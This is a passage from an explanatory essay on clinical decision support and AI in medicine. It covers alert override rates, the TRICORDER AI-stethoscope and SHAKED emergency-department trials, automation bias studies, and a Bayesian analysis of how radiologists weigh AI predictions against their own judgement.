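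In the invented example, 30% of alerts are correct, while 855 of the 865 patients without an alert (98.8%) are correctly left unflagged. Nurses there have good reason to doubt an alert but little reason to doubt its absence. Much of this difference comes from the low base rate, since a tool that never sent an alert would still be right about 95% of patients. A nurse could therefore learn from experience both to dismiss alerts and to feel reassured when there are none, which would explain how one person could make both mistakes in Limongi's ward scenes.

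A higher alert threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, so staff have more reason to comply with alerts but less reason to rely on the system to catch problems. The two kinds of damage can also overlap. Some of the Australian doctors had become suspicious of all alerts after seeing many irrelevant ones. Another said that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that doctors did not rely on them, and so felt no fatigue. Such doctors presumably keep checking for themselves, which takes time but gives some protection when the system misses a problem.

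### When an override is reasonable

Recent override rates vary as widely as the older ones. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, put the rate for drug-interaction alerts above 90%. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a previous anti-inflammatory prescription and about 4% of the rest. They may have reasoned that the patient had already tolerated such a drug, or may have renewed a familiar prescription without much thought.

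The override rate also depends on what researchers count as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) included cases where physicians did not override an alert at first but placed the same order again within 48 hours. A log of only first responses would have recorded those alerts as accepted.

A high override rate does not prove that staff are making mistakes, because they should override most alerts if most are wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts are correct and staff override 90. They make no mistakes if they accept the 10 correct alerts, but if they choose at random, they will override 9 of those 10 on average. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

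This is a good reason to reject most alerts after reading them, but a weaker reason to dismiss them unread, because even a small chance that an alert is useful justifies a glance. In the New York study, clinicians typically received about 4,200 reminders and 970 drug alerts a year. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 14 hours a year, although the interruptions are probably a greater burden than the reading time.

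To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers have to review individual cases. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians usually compared the doctor's stated reason with the patient's chart and with criteria drawn from published guidelines. For instance, they would accept "will monitor as recommended" if monitoring was a suitable way to manage the risk. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, so the wide range probably reflects differences in the studies' criteria and alerts as well as differences between doctors.

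Staff may be ignoring most of the alerts they should follow even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In the study with the highest override rate in the review, doctors overrode 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 84.5% of those overrides appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, doctors therefore wrongly overrode about 15 and accepted about 4. Even if all 4 were worth accepting, doctors overrode roughly 80% of the 19 or so alerts that deserved a response, which is heavy under-reliance by the definitions used here.

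Five of the 23 studies also looked for harm from drugs, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. There is some evidence that the number of alerts contributes to these mistakes. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patients' charts in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. The number of other alerts should not matter if doctors were judging each alert sensibly.

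### The TRICORDER trial

People can ignore an optional tool by not using it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026) reports a trial of one such tool, an AI stethoscope, in 205 UK general practices. The researchers randomly assigned 96 practices, with 701,933 registered patients, to receive the stethoscopes, and the other 109, with 851,242 patients, to continue usual care. The stethoscope records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no results for a weakly pumping heart (a common form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and heart valve disease.

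After 12 months, the practices with the device had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) notes that the interval allows for an increase of at most 2%. Under the protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), the trial was to include enough practices to detect a 22% increase. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease either.

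The 972 doctors and other staff who used the device made 12,725 examinations with it, an average of about 13 each. British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker explains that the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with existing patient records. Users had to connect it to an app on their own phones. False alarms may also have put some of them off, since two-thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure did not have the condition. But the PPV of about one-third was still higher than any of the sepsis models achieved, so the extra work was probably the larger obstacle.

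Patients whom doctors did examine with the device were diagnosed with heart failure at 2.33 times the rate of similar patients in the other practices (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.26). The rate was 3.45 times as high for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as high for valve disease. These figures were made public first, at a conference in August 2025, and newspapers reported them as a success.

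The trial randomised which practices received the device, but doctors chose which patients to use it on, so this second comparison isn't randomised. A doctor who suspects heart failure in a breathless patient is more likely both to use the stethoscope and to order the blood test that leads to a diagnosis. The researchers matched these patients with similar ones who had seen a clinician face to face in the other practices, but who may not have been examined with any stethoscope. Matching can account for recorded differences such as age and other illnesses, but not for a suspicion that the doctor never wrote down. StatsChat adds that the researchers could link records for only about half of the patients examined with the device.

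Medcalf's article attributes the lack of an overall increase mainly to inconsistent use. Low use clearly limited what the device could do, but it doesn't fully explain why the two results differ. The examinations covered at most 1.8% of registered patients. Suppose that, without the device, these patients would have been five times as likely as the others to be diagnosed with heart failure that year, since doctors used it mainly on people with symptoms. They would then have accounted for about 8% of diagnoses. If the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, the total for all patients would rise by about 11%, well above the 2% that the randomised comparison allows. An effect near 1.28, the bottom of the interval, would fit much better. The factor of five is a guess, but multiplying diagnoses by 2.33 even among patients at average risk would have raised the total by slightly more than 2%.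 The true effect for examined patients is therefore probably much smaller than 2.33.

Hinze also describes a separate test of the technology on 357 patients aged 50 or over. An AI stethoscope picked up 92.3% of cases with the sounds of significant valve disease, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary stethoscope. There were only 13 such cases, and some of the researchers were current or former employees of the manufacturer. Trained study coordinators used the AI device on every patient, so the study did not test whether a busy doctor would use it.

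### SHAKED in the emergency department

Doctors can stop using a tool even when its output is nearly always sound, unlike that of the TRICORDER device, which produced many false alarms. SHAKED is a decision-support system built on several large language models. Researchers tested it for four weeks in a busy hospital emergency department, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results from *Nature Medicine*. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. But use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and the time taken by consultations with other specialists fell by a statistically insignificant 9.4 minutes.

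Doctors were also less likely to open SHAKED the longer they had been at work. Each additional hour on shift multiplied the odds of opening it (the chance that they did divided by the chance that they didn't) by 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If the odds kept falling at the same rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and 10% after eight.

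Yesil attributes the decline to exhaustion. Exhaustion could plausibly explain a decline within a shift, but doctors rest between shifts, so it doesn't easily explain why use more than halved over four weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that appropriate advice often contained nothing new to them. Later in a shift, they may also have had fewer new patients to assess or more patients waiting.

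The odds of doctors using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which Yesil takes as a sign that they saved it for complex decisions. If so, some of the fall in use may have been as reasonable as rejecting an irrelevant alert, because a doctor loses little by skipping advice on an easy case. Greater accuracy would have done little to increase use, because 99 of 100 sampled outputs were already appropriate.

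## Accepting output that is wrong

Doctors who stop using a tool lose its correct output, but they also avoid being misled by its mistakes. Those who keep using it have to notice when it is wrong, which is the other half of the fourth premise. *Automation bias* is the tendency to act on a tool's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

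### Commission and omission

People make a *commission error* when they act on a wrong recommendation, and an *omission error* when they fail to act because the tool flagged nothing. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes its main examples of both from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In the paper's example of an omission error, a pilot fails to correct a drift in altitude because the autopilot gives no warning, even though the altimeter doesn't match the flight plan.

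Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a 2017 experiment, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, students did worse with incorrect decision support than with none, making 33.3% more omission errors and 65.8% more commission errors.

Omission errors are harder to study in a working hospital. A log records what a nurse did with an alert, but researchers can't tell from it whether the nurse would have checked a patient sooner without the software.

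### Weak and strong automation bias

A wrong decision counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction that no instrument contradicts makes a commission error but does not show automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise it as contradictory. They exclude cases where an unreasonable workload makes checking impractical.

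They then divide automation bias by how the person handled the evidence. In *weak automation bias*, the person follows the tool without checking, while in *strong automation bias*, the person follows it despite having seen contrary evidence. In Adam Hart's account of the dialysis patient, the charge nurse ordered fluids and repeated the order after Hart warned about the patient's kidneys. If the charge nurse trusted the alert more than the warning, that was strong automation bias.

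But the charge nurse may simply have been following hospital protocol. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable. They still preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Helping people in that position to spot errors would not change much, because they accept output they already don't believe.

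Weak and strong bias probably have different causes. People may save effort by using the tool's output in place of their own search for information, or they may trust the tool more than its record justifies. Work by Skitka and colleagues suggests that which cause matters more depends on how hard the output is to check. A belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice when all the relevant information was easy to see, but was a much weaker predictor when the information took more effort to find.

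Weak automation bias is close to *complacency*, in which people detect fewer malfunctions when they monitor an automatic system than when they do the task by hand. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who failed to notice that their ship was off course, could be an example of either. Complacency refers to the poor monitoring, while automation bias refers to the decision that follows. Better monitoring should reduce both complacency and weak bias, but it can't correct strong bias, because the person already has the evidence.

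### Reasonable trust in a fallible tool

Someone can accept a wrong answer without reasoning badly. Suppose that a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases, a tool answers correctly in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, with the tool right in 18 and the doctor right in 8. If the doctor has nothing else to go on, she does best by following the tool every time, which raises the number of correct answers from 80 to 90. A researcher who counted only the correct judgements that the tool had overturned would still report an automation bias rate of 8%.

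Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an objection of this kind, that deferring to a tool looks rational when people lack confidence in their own judgement and have had good experience with the tool. They reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches the tool's actual reliability, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't sure. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with this kind of income, but follows the rating because the system is usually accurate.

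The loan officer does seem biased, because they had a specific reason to distrust the tool in this case. The reply is less convincing when nothing marks the case as unusual, as with the 8 lost cases in the example above. Jovchevski and colleagues propose judging calibration by whether people's decisions turn out to be correct. That requires counting all the times people deferred, including those when deferring helped, so a single wrong decision isn't enough to judge by.

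### The pathology experiment

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) provide such a count in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates for the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

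Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold after choosing the other side on their own. The switch corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and overturned a correct one 38 times. Those 38 cases make up 7% of the aided estimates, which is the reported automation bias rate.

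By this measure, deferring to the AI did slightly more harm than good, although a difference of nine cases could easily be due to chance. But the AI clearly helped the experts get closer to the true percentage. Their average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because an estimate can become more accurate and still cross to the wrong side of the line, as when the true figure is 24% and an expert moves from 10% to 26%. Which result matters more depends on whether the laboratory needs the percentage itself or only a decision about the DNA test.

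The 7% figure is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among the remaining estimates. But an expert who estimates the same image twice will sometimes give answers on different sides of 25%, even without help. The team did not run a second unaided round, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

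There were 19 reversals in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. In general, experts moved further towards the AI's estimates when they were short of time, and more experienced experts moved less.

Jovchevski and colleagues use an earlier report of this experiment as their example of strong automation bias, because the experts had already judged correctly. That reading assumes the experts still remembered their judgement two weeks later. They may not have, and they may have looked at the AI's number before studying the image again. The experiment shows that experts went from correct judgements to wrong ones, but it can't show whether they knowingly set aside what they had seen.

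### Trained physicians and wrong diagnoses

Training in how AI fails might make people less likely to accept wrong output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources, but did not have to.

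The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unchanged and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

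Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages include the three unaltered cases. If both groups did equally well on those, physicians' first-choice accuracy in the altered cases was about 62%, nearly 30 points lower than with correct advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. The team later tested a behavioural nudge as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

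An experiment with radiologists found a much larger drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Part of this drop may reflect reasonable trust, since the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

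Wrong advice can also have little visible effect in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients and examines whether physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and there was no significant difference in the diagnoses, tests or treatments recorded. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis compared the notes as a whole, so it doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

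### Is the machine to blame?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that Qazi's result shows the ordinary effect of bad information, whatever its source. A mistaken note from a senior colleague might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. The trial can't rule this out because it compared correct and incorrect advice that the physicians knew came from ChatGPT, and no group received the same errors from a person.

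The study also had no group without advice. The 84.9% score includes whatever the physicians gained from correct recommendations, so part of the gap between the groups may be help that the second group never received, in addition to any harm from being misled. Lyell's experiment with medical students avoids this problem because some of them worked without support.

The objection is right about what the trial can prove, but a wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much even if a human consultant could have caused the same mistake. Automation bias, by definition, requires only that people follow the tool over available contrary evidence, even if they would trust another person just as much. The researchers designed the tool's errors so that doctors could catch them.

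The objection matters most for choosing a remedy. Teaching people about the weaknesses of AI should help if they defer to a machine because it is a machine. It will help less if they have trouble resisting any plausible suggestion, in which case a hospital would do better to reduce the number of wrong suggestions or change when staff see suggestions.

### Beliefs that resist the evidence

In Qazi's trial, physicians had to find the mistake in a single written case. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians repeated feedback that could have exposed the tool's error. Their two experiments recruited 105 and 118 physicians through an online survey platform. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". The physician decided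 whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

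| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated "highly sensitive" patients more often and rated the drug as more effective for them. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable this system seemed. Neither made a significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

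When physicians followed the AI's labels, they made the labels look more accurate. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients would then recover, compared with 14 of the others. This gap comes entirely from the physician's choices about whom to treat, but it looks like evidence that the labels are correct. To find the error, the physician would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

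The second experiment rules out this explanation. Because the drug did nothing, about 21 of 30 patients would recover in each group however many were treated. The physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group. They also gave the useless drug 47 out of 100 even for patients whom the AI had marked as poor candidates. This is a separate mistake, because people often credit an ineffective treatment when most patients recover anyway, with or without an AI label.

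Vinas and colleagues accept that it may have been sensible for the physicians to defer to the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, and most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers had not told them whether anyone had validated the AI. These reasons could justify treating one group more often, at least at first, but they justify the final ratings less well, because those should have reflected the recoveries the physicians had just seen.

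Neither experiment included a group whose labels came from a person, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too. An earlier study by the same team, from 2025, gives the objection some support, because members of the public showed the same pattern when using a classification that the researchers had not explicitly presented as the work of an AI.

### The same error under two labels

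Researchers can isolate the effect of attributing advice to a machine by giving everyone the same wrong advice and randomly varying only its apparent source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. The researchers randomly labelled the suggestion as coming from either a colleague or an AI grader.

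The suggestion was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. A list on the screen showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark without subject knowledge. The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair mark.

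In the harsh version, the average gap was 1.39 points when the suggestion was labelled as coming from a colleague and 1.59 when it was labelled as coming from the AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap under the human label. In the lenient version, the gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, and the difference was not significant.

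These figures largely support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. If every teacher had kept the suggested mark, the gap would have been three points. About 46% of that error remained when the harsh mark carried a colleague's name, and the AI label raised this to 53%. Most of the error that remained under the AI label was therefore also present under a colleague's name. It is less clear how much of it came from the suggestion, because no group marked the exercise without one and some teachers may be strict or generous markers anyway. But the AI label had its own effect on harsh marks, which we would not expect from the objection alone.

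It is unclear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent. But they report that teachers rated the human marker's ability higher than the AI's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may partly have been justifying decisions they had already made. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain.

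A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found a stronger effect. Participants played a game in which they chose whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Because these participants acted against a judgement they had already formed, the experiment is better evidence of strong automation bias than the pathology experiment, although a game between strangers is very different from a decision about a patient.

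An AI label can also make people rely less on advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge whether patients in written cases had a urinary tract infection. The physicians then received a result presented as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test, a common urine test, with the same stated accuracy. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

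This experiment compared AI with a familiar test, whereas Goulas and Klingbeil compared it with a person, so the Danish physicians may have been wary of the AI more because it was new than because it was a machine. Their caution would give some protection against wrong predictions, but it also reduced the influence of correct ones. They were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

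## Weighing a prediction against one's own judgement

A nurse can only follow or reject an instruction to give fluids, but many tools output a probability. A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% and then sees an AI prediction of 60% has to decide how far to revise that estimate. The right amount depends on how reliable the prediction is and how much of the evidence behind it the doctor has already taken into account.

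### Why information should not hurt

Free information can't make an ideal reasoner do worse on average, because they can ignore it and will change a decision only when they expect the change to help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the most that a decision-maker could reduce their expected losses by using it, which is never less than zero. A good test still misleads people in the cases it gets wrong, but an ideal reasoner gains at least as much from the other cases as they lose in those.

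An ideal reasoner combines evidence using Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Odds of 1:1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3:1 mean 75%. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, how many times more likely the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. The reasoner updates by multiplying the odds by this ratio.

Amin and colleagues use a case like this one to show that a prediction can be worth more to someone with evidence of their own than it would be by itself. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1:99. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10:99, or about 9%. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises them to 100:99, or about 50%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 20%, neither finding alone would change the decision, but the two together would.

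But if the tool had only picked up the same finding as the doctor, its prediction would add nothing and the right answer would still be 9%. A doctor who multiplied anyway would count one finding twice and treat the patient as a result. Amin and colleagues therefore define the benefit of a prediction as its value to an ideal reasoner with the same knowledge, minus a penalty for how the person actually uses it. If the penalty is larger than that value, the person decides better without the tool.

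### The radiology experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a penalty among 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists diagnosed past patients from Stanford's hospital using chest X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. For each possible finding, the radiologists reported a probability and, unless they had ruled the finding out, decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

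The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group each assessed 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists each assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In the last two versions, the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without a prediction.

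The predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw 50 example X-rays with its output.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%, so "correct" in this experiment means agreeing with an expert panel. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

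The AI had an AUC of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined each radiologist's probability with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' judgement contained useful information that the AI's did not. The table shows how each type of information changed the radiologists' probabilities, in percentage points. Distance from the panel is measured by counting its verdict as either 0% or 100%.

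| | Distance from the AI's prediction | Distance from the panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Change from adding AI predictions | −4.0 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Change from adding clinical history | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.9 |

The radiologists clearly took notice of the AI, because they moved their probabilities nearly a fifth of the way towards its predictions. But this brought them no closer to the panel on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did.

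The average combines gains and losses. Seeing the AI's prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's when the predicted probability of a finding was close to zero, but moved them further away when it was between about 20% and 60%. Predictions above 80% were too rare to judge. The AI also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

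An uncertain prediction would help an ideal reasoner only a little, but it would not make their judgement worse. Radiologists could see whether the AI's figure was near zero or in the middle, so they could have ignored the figures in the middle. The harm must therefore come from how they used the predictions.

The claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists depends heavily on using the panel as the standard. When the researchers instead used the average judgement of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI ranked only at the 43rd or 48th percentile, depending on whether those radiologists had seen the clinical history. This standard probably favours the radiologists, who may share habits that the AI lacks. Across the alternative standards, showing radiologists AI predictions alongside the X-ray moved their assessments anywhere from 0.6 points closer to the standard to 1.9 points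 further away, so the benefit doesn't appear large under any of them.

The gain from clinical history is small and less certain. It fell to a non-significant 0.2 points when the researchers corrected for some radiologists' tendency to report probabilities that were too high or too low. The panel had also seen the histories, so radiologists who saw them may have been more likely to agree with it.

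CheXpert is also an older model. A current one might be more accurate, and radiologists might give it more weight. The experiment is better evidence about how people combine two readings of an image than about what AI can now do in radiology.

### Automation neglect and double counting

To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what an ideal reasoner would have concluded from each radiologist's own judgement and the AI's prediction. They then described the radiologists' actual beliefs with an equation:

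log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the AI's evidence. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so *b* and *d* act as weights. An ideal reasoner sets both weights to 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them.

*Automation neglect* means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own judgement (*b* below *d*). Agarwal and colleagues use *automation bias* to mean giving it more weight (*b* above *d*). The term usually means following a tool over contrary evidence, but in their sense a person can show automation bias even when they agree with the AI. *Signal dependence neglect* means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they overlap, such as two readings of the same X-ray. Economists often call this *correlation neglect*.

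The best-fitting version of the equation had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88. AI evidence with a strength of 9:1 therefore moved the radiologists only as far as evidence of about 1.8:1 should have. That version also assumed that the radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own. Versions in which they allowed for the overlap between the two fitted clearly worse.

Automation neglect can't explain the harm on its own. Someone who gives their own judgement the right weight and the AI too little will adjust their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. An ideal reasoner would also have changed any decision they change, so they gain less than they could from seeing the prediction but never lose by it.

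Signal dependence neglect can make people adjust their estimates too far or even in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, about the rate in the experiment. A radiologist and an AI both look at the same faint shadow and put the probability at 30%. Because 30% is twice the base rate, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the finding, with a strength of about 2.4:1. A radiologist who treats it as independent will multiply their own odds by 2.4 and arrive at 51%. If the AI has only picked up the same shadow, the right answer is still 30%. It could even be lower if the AI usually gives a higher figure for such a shadow when the finding is real, because its 30% would then be mild evidence against the finding.

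The data show this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, while the ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent:

| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the panel |
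|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further |

These effects add up to almost nothing when weighted by their shares, so the AI changed many judgements without improving the average. This result also led Agarwal and colleagues to favour giving most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

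The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The estimate of 0.26 depends on taking the radiologists' reported probabilities literally, but the finding may be present in only 10% of the cases that a radiologist rates at 20%. After the researchers adjusted the unaided reports to match how often the panel confirmed a finding, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64. The two weights were nearly equal, which leaves little automation neglect. But the version in which radiologists ignored the overlap still fitted best.

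### When two mistakes cancel

A person who double-counts shared evidence and also gives the AI too little weight may end up close to the right answer. Suppose their own odds are 1:1. The AI's evidence looks like 9:1, but most of it comes from features they have already considered, and only 2:1 is new.

| How the person uses the AI's evidence | Resulting odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only what is new, at full weight (ideal) | 2:1 | 67% |
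| Treats it all as new, at full weight | 9:1 | 90% |
| Treats it all as new, at a weight of 0.3 | 9^0.3, or about 1.9:1 | 66% |
| Counts only what is new, at a weight of 0.3 | 2^0.3, or about 1.2:1 | 55% |

The person who makes both mistakes is only one percentage point off. If training persuades them to trust the AI fully but does not mention the overlap, their estimate will rise from 66% to 90%, and with an action threshold of 80% they would give unnecessary treatment. If training teaches them about the overlap but does not address their distrust, their estimate will drop to 55%, and with a threshold of 60% they would withhold treatment that was worth giving.

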